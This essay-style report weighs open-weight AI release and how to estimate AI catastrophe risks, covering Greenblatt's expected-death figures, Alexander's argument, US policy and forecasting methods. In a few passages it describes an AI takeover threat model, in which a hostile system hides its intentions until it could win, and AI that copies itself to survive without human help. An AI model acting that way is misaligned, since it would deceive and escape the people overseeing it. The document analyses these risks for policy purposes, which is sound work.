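Two years after Kapoor and colleagues published their steps, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models. It also recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new comparison after release, because people can make a published model more dangerous by retraining it.

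### An estimate in lives

In 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons of mass destruction. It was most worried about biological weapons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then estimated, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause around 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. In most years nobody would die, but the average includes a small chance of a pandemic.

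His baseline is a world in which no developer publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards. The figure therefore measures the effect of a policy for the whole industry. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the next release adds far fewer than 100,000 deaths.

The post's figures don't quite give 100,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt uses the example of COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year (30 million × 0.001). Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more".

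Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases account for much of the average. Such cases could close the gap, since an added 0.007% chance of a pandemic that killed a billion people would contribute another 70,000 expected deaths. But he doesn't show such a calculation, so readers can't tell whether the 100,000 figure already includes these deaths.

Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for wider economic damage, which gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. With 30,000 deaths, the cost would be $30 billion to $300 billion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights match the higher range, because they would have to raise world output by 0.1% to 1%. Özcan and colleagues cite a study that expects open-source software to contribute about 2.2% to output in the long run. That figure is not directly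 comparable with his, because it covers all open-source software, while he compares publishing certain models with offering the same models in closed form, which would still give customers much of the benefit.

He thinks the ordinary harms of publishing such models would outweigh the ordinary benefits. But he concludes that publishing them would probably do more good than harm overall, because it might reduce the risk of humans losing control of much more powerful AI later. Researchers outside the companies could study the weights directly, and the public would better understand what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes.

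With a world population of about 8 billion, a 20% risk is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Dividing the 100,000 deaths from a year of open weights by 1.6 billion gives the proportional cut in the later risk that would offset them. The table repeats the calculation for lower estimates of the later risk, and for five years of open weights, or 500,000 deaths.

| Share of humanity AI is expected to kill later | Expected deaths | Cut needed to offset one year | Cut needed to offset five years |
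|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200 |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 | 0.6%, or 1 in 160 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 | 6.25%, or 1 in 16 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 12.5%, or 1 in 8 | 62.5%, or 5 in 8 |

Even if the later risk is 20 times lower than Greenblatt estimates, open weights would need to cut it by only 1/800 to offset a year of deaths. If the later risk is 0.01%, they would need to cut it by an eighth, which is a lot to expect from extra outside research. The table counts only deaths, so anyone who also cares about humanity losing control of its future would accept a smaller cut.

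But even if only a small cut in the later risk is needed, open weights might not achieve it, or might not reduce that risk at all. Greenblatt notes that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful. A commenter on the post added that they would give near-leading models to countries such as North Korea, which probably can't build their own. On Greenblatt's figures, raising the later risk by 1 in 16,000 would double the expected deaths. His conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights raise or lower that risk, which nobody has measured. It is also unclear how far to trust a figure such as 30%.

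### Whether researchers need the largest models

One reply to Greenblatt questions the research benefit he hopes for. The commenter looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, R1 and V3, and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models. If so, publishing small models and keeping large ones closed would give society most of that benefit with less danger. Small models will become able to help with biological weapons later than large ones, and developers can remove virology from their training data without losing many customers.

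Greenblatt answered that researchers do use some fairly large models and will use larger ones as their software improves. But he accepted that the benefit was uncertain and saw a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering". This is a large concession, because the benefit to research is one of only two reasons he gives for thinking that open weights reduce the later risk.

Greenblatt mostly compares publishing capable models with keeping them closed. The exchange usefully adds another option, a small open model, which avoids much of that choice. Giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models would also avoid much of it, and Greenblatt says this would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. He also wants companies that publish capable models to filter out virology data, which he guesses would cut the danger by half or two-thirds, and he wants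 better screening of synthetic DNA orders. An analysis that omits these options could recommend a release that is better than keeping the model closed but worse than another option.

He expects open weights to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

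The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) observes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one has happened. Urging people to prepare therefore takes a lot of effort and usually fails, so he would do it only where waiting for the first small disaster would leave it too late to act.

This test leads him to favour early action against an AI takeover, because a hostile and very intelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Hacking fails the test because, although criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would respond long before the internet collapsed.

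Biological terrorism is harder to classify. Alexander argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack would kill perhaps two people instead of one, and governments would then ban the models. He also notes that most such terrorists have been incompetent, and that the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. But a median of zero is not very reassuring, because the average could still be very high. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the average would be 300,000 deaths per attack.

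Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose AI took a year to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it by a thousand. If terrorists attempted an attack once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt that year would be 61%. If they averaged four attempts a year, it would be 2%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking alone will alarm people enough to serve as a warning.

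A ban also can't remove copies that people already have. It would stop developers from publishing more dangerous models, but the one used in the first attack would still be available, and others could improve it. Özcan and colleagues therefore argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Alexander's plan works best if the warning comes from a model that is only slightly dangerous.

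Alexander's argument about AI takeover relies on open models staying about six months behind the best closed ones. If developers learned to make closed models safe, people would then have six months to use those models to prepare for dangerous open ones. The House chairs say nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Yet their own example shows a five-month gap, close to Alexander's figure. They disagree with him mostly about whether a few months is long enough to be safe.

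### Whether to campaign against release

Greenblatt and Alexander both advise people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open weights, though neither campaigns for them. Greenblatt calls releasing such models "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that released them would be acting aggressively and unilaterally, unless an impartial, legitimate body such as a citizens' assembly had made the decision. He still wants people to press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about the dangers, and he has some sympathy for those who simply say a release would be unacceptably dangerous.

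Alexander would publish an honest prediction and otherwise do nothing. He thinks a campaign would use up the movement's political influence and still lose. He would support a good policy that happened to hurt open models, as long as its supporters admitted the damage.

Both are weighing whether to campaign against a release as well as the release itself, and the two choices have different consequences. Someone could think that a release would be harmful and also that protesting would achieve nothing. But this reasoning applies to activists with limited influence, and a regulator deciding whether to permit the release shouldn't factor in the political capital that activists would use up by opposing it.

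### What to do when the evidence is weak

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers, based on demonstrated safety rather than "ideology or commercial pressure". Developers would share a model more widely as evidence accumulated that they could control its risks. At present, the researchers say, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

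The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would set the level of scrutiny by comparing a model with the best closed ones, and would require the most intensive testing for any open model that exceeds them. This is practical, but it brings back the moving baseline. Zhipu's model could match Mythos Preview and still count as ordinary if the best closed models had improved since.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, takes the opposite view. It argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It points out that others besides model developers can prevent harm, such as banks, which can block suspicious payments, and suppliers, which can control dangerous materials. It also argues that strict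 rules are hardest on open developers, who can't easily comply because they can't monitor or recall their models.

The essay is right that restrictions have downsides, and an analysis should count these even when nobody can see the product that a restriction prevented. It is less convincing when it treats low confidence as a reason to leave a model unrestricted. If experts are unsure whether the chance of a disaster is 0.01% or 1%, the true chance may be higher than their best guess as well as lower. The author also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave criminals negligible advantages, but the evidence about Zhipu's model makes this hard to defend for hacking.

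The essay accepts that the law could require outside testing and a documented decision before any frontier release. Both sides could therefore support the same test and differ only on what should happen if its results were unclear. In that case, Özcan and colleagues would hold the model back, while the essay would let the developer publish it.

### Owning a model or asking permission

Many supporters of open weights care about ownership as well as consequences. Alexander is neutral on whether to ban open weights, but he writes that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people become free yeomen, who owned their own land, or corporate serfs. The AI Frontiers essay similarly warns of an economy in which people must rent their "digital plows" from a handful of companies.

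Kapoor and colleagues also point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for its users, while anyone can change an open model to follow different rules. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, argue that democracy depends on dispersed power and on citizens who can judge important technologies for themselves, and that neither is possible if a few private companies keep the knowledge to themselves.

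An analyst can restate much of this as outcomes. A user of a closed model faces some chance that the owner will raise the price, lose private data or withdraw the service. Anthropic withdrew service in June 2026. According to The Next Web, the US order restricted access by nationality, which the company couldn't enforce on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Anyone running a downloaded model could have kept working. Analysts can estimate how often such interruptions happen and what they cost. They can also ask whether dispersed power makes abuses of government less likely, though they have much less evidence for this.

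Part of the case for open-weight models is hard to express in terms of outcomes. Suppose Grace uses a closed model to run her newspaper, and everyone knows that the model's owner will never raise the price, refuse a request or read her files. An outcome table would show no loss, but Grace might still object that she publishes by someone else's permission. An analyst could add a line for "dependence" and give it a negative value, but that number would only measure how strongly she objects, and she may think that no discount could compensate her. Her objection is coherent, and better estimates of the outcomes wouldn't resolve it.

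It also doesn't establish that open weights are the right remedy. Asawa and Gonzalez note that most organisations can't afford to train leading models, and that publishing weaker ones wouldn't change who holds power. They don't accept that the only options are unrestricted release and a few powerful companies, and they propose well-funded public-interest institutions whose researchers could study the best models from the inside without depending on the companies' goodwill. Grace would still need permission, but the public would know more about the people who decide whether to give it.

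Appeals to freedom don't all support openness, because people who bear the risks can also make a principled objection. A developer that publishes a dangerous model exposes strangers to risks they never agreed to, even if the average outcome is good. How much risk those people would accept is a separate question.

### US policy after the letter

Google and OpenAI signed the industry letter, leaving Anthropic as the best-known company that had not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive thought barring American firms from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. He preferred tighter control of the advanced chips that authoritarian governments need. Anthropic supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but Alexander found this position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have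 dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a plan for the government to test advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the voluntary scheme would exclude open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that it would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

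An outcome analysis would not exempt a model from testing before release just because it is open. If an open and a closed model were equally dangerous, testing the open one would matter more, because its developer could not correct a mistake after release. The exemption makes more sense if open models stay well behind closed ones, since tests of the leading models would then give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

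The House chairs published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says the two committees also examined whether American firms must choose between expensive closed US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairs compare the situation to Huawei, the Chinese company whose telephone equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

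The report combines harms that call for different policies. One is American companies' dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. Yet a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded, so the company depends on the developer mostly for future versions. Another possible harm is that user data will reach China, but the committees say that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces this risk.

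Misuse by criminals is a separate problem. The chairs warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. Barring the model from federal contracts would not prevent this, because criminals can download it without a contract. An American alternative would not prevent it either. One only as capable as Zhipu's model would reduce dependence on China and add little to the danger from criminals, who already have the Chinese model. A much more capable one could reduce dependence further, but it would also give criminals capabilities they don't already have.

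## Where the probabilities come from and how far to trust them

Greenblatt's conclusion about open weights depends heavily on how many people he expects AI to kill later. An error of a factor of 100 in that number could reverse his conclusion, and estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by at least that much.

Analysts get probabilities from records of past events, models of how an event would happen, and expert judgement. For AI-assisted fraud and hacking, they can use all three. Estimates of the probability of human extinction depend almost entirely on judgement, and researchers disagree about whether governments should use them at all.

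### Records, models and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call a group of similar cases a reference class. The estimate depends on which class the insurer chooses, such as drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that this choice might change a car insurer's estimate by 20%, leaving it accurate enough to set a price.

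An analyst who understands the causes of an event can sometimes estimate its probability without direct precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

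Experts can also state a probability directly. They may have records and causes in mind, but nobody else can check how they got from these to the number.

| Harm | Records | Model of the causes | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car crash | Plentiful | Rarely needed | Which drivers are similar |
| A huge asteroid impact | Small impacts only | Physics links size, frequency and damage | Fairly little |
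| AI-assisted hacking | Many attacks, though AI is changing them | Analysts can list the steps of an attack | How much AI helps at each step |
| AI takeover | None | No accepted theory | Almost everything |

### Breaking a disaster into steps

Hacking is the AI risk we have the best chance of calculating. Computer break-ins are common enough to produce statistics, and people can trace their causes, as Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

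Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would rise to $30 million.

Murray and colleagues took their starting values from attack data, case studies and expert review. For one of their nine risk models, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each quantity, given its scores on two hacking tests. They also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for all nine risk models. In seven of these risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk.

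The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, but published them so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree. Even with good records of past attacks, estimating the effect of AI still depends largely on judgement.

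Engineers call the general method probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power, where analysts estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, produced a version for AI. An assessor works through a list of the system's abilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. For each, the assessor writes out a chain of events that ends in harm and estimates each step. In a simple case:

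chance of harm = chance that the ability exists × chance that someone misuses it if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm

Test results can inform the probability estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can treat this as partial evidence of how often criminals would succeed.

Assessors place each likelihood in one of nine broad bands, from 1 in 10 or more down to less than one in a trillion, instead of giving an exact figure. This avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of three steps has a chance somewhere between 1% and 10%, the chance of the whole chain is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

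If members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest well-supported estimate. Its summary also shows the highest risk found in each part of the system. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate first, but the result is not a best guess. An official who also gave extra weight to the worst cases would be adding caution twice.

The method also suits a power station better than an AI model. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a station's generators and transformers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They accept that nobody can properly validate estimates of unprecedented events, and that two teams might get different answers. Their tool was still in early user testing when they described it. Its main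 advantage over an estimate given without its reasoning is that critics can find the step they disagree with.

### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor, who earlier helped develop the six steps for marginal risk, object to governments basing policy on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that nobody has adequate grounds for estimating it. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they accept that companies may find such forecasts useful.

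Extinction by AI has no reference class, so past frequencies don't provide its probability. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

No theory can supply the probabilities either. The asteroid calculation works because an impact is a purely physical event, whereas AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid model. Such an estimate also doesn't address whether humans would keep control.

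That leaves judgement, and experts' judgements differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in forecasting and good records at it, spent months estimating such risks and trying to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
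|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a figure at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. These forecasts predate almost every AI system now in use, so they are mainly useful as evidence of how widely informed people can disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined the forecasters' reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster, only speculation that anyone might offer.

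The estimates may be too high for several reasons. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A popular scoring rule, the logarithmic score, also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a figure near the top of their range.

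There could also be biases in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor find the arguments for these less persuasive and set them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

### Whether a track record helps

People might still trust a forecaster who has often been right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event. G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so G would say 1% for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecasters predict different sets of events, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

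F is the better forecaster, but it would be hard to tell from their scores. Their forecasts differ only for the rarest 1% of events, and luck in the other 99% hides the small difference this makes. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, they would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared error of each forecast. So G could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

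Such exaggeration is easier to detect than this example suggests. The example requires so many forecasts partly because F and G forecast different events and the scores count all of them. If F and G forecast the same events, and a researcher compared them only on events to which F gave a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough under either rule.

But this better test wouldn't settle much about AI. A thousand forecasts about dam failures and bank collapses would show whether G exaggerates those dangers, though G might still be right or wrong about AI for unrelated reasons. G's forecasts of extinction by AI can't be tested the same way, because nobody can collect a thousand cases where it was possible.

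### What governments owe the people they restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also needs a premise about politics, because the uncertainty of a forecast doesn't by itself show that a government should ignore it. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government bans powerful open-weight models, people who would have gained from them can demand an explanation. They could reasonably reject the explanation that the experts' median estimate was 3% if the experts can't explain that number.

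Under this premise, public policy has to meet a higher standard than private decisions, because a government imposes its decisions on people who don't share its hunches, while a company can act on a hunch about its own product. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can still use predictions about AI's test scores or its effect on jobs, because forecasters can build a relevant track record and the policies involved usually restrict people less.

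Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials interpret probability estimates. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

### A newer survey of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates collected from 272 AI experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to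 catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. If governments and companies did nothing more about AI risk than they already do, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. They also gave estimates for a world where governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

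| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, existing practices | Catastrophe by 2030, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are much higher than the tournament's, largely because the event is much less extreme. The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. At Greenblatt's value of $1 million to $10 million per life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, or 10 to 100 times the threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting expensive cyberattacks that kill few people. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the harms already exceeded that every year.

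Combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone design a biological weapon fits both of the top two rows, and catastrophes of different kinds might happen together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance for the risks they studied, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

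The panel has other limits. Its members study AI risk but don't necessarily have good forecasting records. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Many members volunteered, and volunteers may be unusually worried. As few as 34 people rated some risks, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the average for dangerous capabilities. The range shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't measure how wrong all of them might be.

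Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only average researchers' guesses. The Delphi study is better because the experts had to consider each other's reasons, and the researchers published many of those reasons. But the published reasons mostly explain why an expert is worried, not how they reached a number. One expert wrote that the potential for catastrophic misuse remains even with safety measures in place, which fits an estimate of 2% as well as one of 12%.

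For an outcome analysis, the difference between the two columns matters more than either total, because a policymaker needs to know what a measure would achieve. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a single "probability of doom" leaves this unclear. Companies make their AI controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to define "no safety work". The Delphi study addresses this by asking experts about two scenarios. But it described the precautions only briefly, and the experts may have imagined different ones, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the benefit of any particular law.

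### Estimating what has never happened

Probabilities can be estimated even without precedents. Some aviation standards require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so engineers can't show that a new design meets the standard by counting its crashes. Instead, they analyse how its parts could fail.

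Bayesian analysts treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, even if the only evidence is that nothing has happened yet. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a new kind of disaster is either 10% or 0.1%, and considers the two equally likely. Her estimate for the coming year is about 5%. After ten years without a disaster, she should give the higher figure a probability of only 26%, and her estimate falls to 2.7%.

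A colleague who started 90% sure of the higher figure would revise the same way and end up at 7.6%. More quiet years would bring the two estimates closer together, but neither person could use the first ten to prove the other's starting point wrong.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that unprecedented events can't have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that people have so little evidence about extinction from AI that a forecaster's starting assumptions determine most of the answer. The aviation example supports them in one respect, since engineers can test the parts of an aircraft separately.

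### What a 25% chance can mean

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask what they are based on. He separates chance from epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, and illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen a star on one side and two blank sides, and you know nothing about the other three.

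| Measure | Question | Chance of a star | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How much does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
| Plausibility | How much does the evidence fail to rule out? | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have no star |
| Probability | How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die's sides you haven't seen. If you could see every side, all three measures would be the same.

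Lohn represents an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these would be 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he divides the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the two certainties, which leaves ignorance out of the calculation.

As a result, very different views can produce the same probability. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25. Lohn shows that this could mean either of the following:

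| Expert's view | Belief | Plausibility | What it would tell a policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | The expert claims to know everything relevant, and the rest is chance. More research won't change the figure, so decide whether the risk is worth taking. |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | The expert has almost no evidence either way. Research could change the figure greatly, so pay for it and avoid decisions that nobody can reverse. |

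In the second case, a small amount of evidence can change the probability a lot. If a study moved 0.004 from ignorance to certainty that the catastrophe won't happen, its probability would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

That sensitivity is a reason to distrust the original 25%. Lohn's formula in effect assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the visible ones. Someone who instead split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 49.9% from the same view. With this much ignorance, the probability depends mostly on which convention the analyst chooses.

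The method also has trouble combining experts' views. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are simply ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because both offer some evidence for it and neither offers any against it. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is only 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls such variation an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", since they may judge their own ignorance as badly as they judge the risk.

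Lohn suggests that high plausibility figures might lead governments to act more aggressively. High plausibility alone shouldn't be enough to justify this, because a danger nobody had studied would have a plausibility of 100%. His most useful proposal, which needs no new mathematics, is that policymakers who hear a probability should ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

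### Choosing a policy without an agreed number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to choose a policy, and its choice makes sense only if the probability lies within a certain range. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, and strict limits on AI development would cost $50 billion and reduce the chance of the disaster by 60%. The limits are worth their cost if that chance is above about 0.8%. A government that rejects them to save money is acting as though the chance is lower than that.

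Narayanan and Kapoor are vulnerable to this objection. They say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast such risks reliably. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* also describe the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", which is hard to justify without some idea of how large those risks are.

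They could answer that a government may reject the limits because it can't justify them to the public, even if the risk might be high. This answer is consistent, but it treats restricting people as needing more justification than exposing them to danger. Someone who lives with the danger could use the same premise to argue against allowing it, because "the risk is small enough to allow" is also a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

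Officials can sometimes avoid the dispute by checking a policy against the whole range of estimates. Suppose the government could also spend $5 billion to protect hospitals from hackers and prepare for pandemics. This programme would prevent $8 billion of ordinary losses whatever happens with AI, and cut the expected loss from the AI disaster by 10%. The table gives the net gain from each policy in billions of dollars.

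| Chance of the disaster | Protection programme | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +3.1 | −49.4 |
| 0.1% | +4 | −44 |
| 1% | +13 | +10 |
| 10% | +103 | +550 |

The programme is worth having at every estimate, so the government can start it without settling the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But such a policy can still be much too weak. If the chance is 10%, a government that adopted only the programme would give up most of the available benefit. The same commenter made this point by asking whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

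The table also shows which evidence would be worth gathering. The strict limits become the better of the two policies when the chance of disaster is a little over 1%, so officials need to know only whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Even this may be difficult to establish. If the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% applied to this disaster, the strict limits would be the better policy at 3% but not at 0.38%.

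### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor develop their preference in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and resilience as their main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means that a society can withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

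A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), divides the proposals into four groups. One protects democratic institutions and civil society, another builds the technical and policy skills that effective defences require, and a third contains measures that help however AI develops. The last group assumes that AI will stay under human control, so someone who thinks a takeover is likely has no reason to accept those measures as a precaution.

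Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI still like their policies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the gradual spread of AI so far doesn't show that it belongs with past technologies. But it says their policy conclusions may be correct, partly because AI is so unusual that slowing down work on defences would be dangerous.

Resilience is most useful against harms that leave survivors who can recover. Backup systems can get a hospital working again after a cyberattack, and better public health services can limit a pandemic. Nobody recovers from extinction, so the only resilience measures that can help against it are those that work beforehand, such as making computer systems harder for an AI to take over. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is substantial will therefore want other safeguards as well.

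Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates of risk with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers don't yet understand their models well enough to offer such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems.

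## How much risk the people affected will accept

A government that knew the exact chance of an AI disaster would still have to decide whether to accept it. People who agree on every fact can reasonably give very different answers, depending on how much they value extra wealth and longer lives. In a recent survey, half of Australians refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk, but a review of 12 AI developers found that none had stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. It is unclear whose tolerance a limit should reflect when nobody can opt out of the danger.

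### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Amara and Ben disagreed about releasing a model because Ben gave the worst outcome double weight. Ben chose that weight himself, but economists try to derive such weights from how much people value money and safety.

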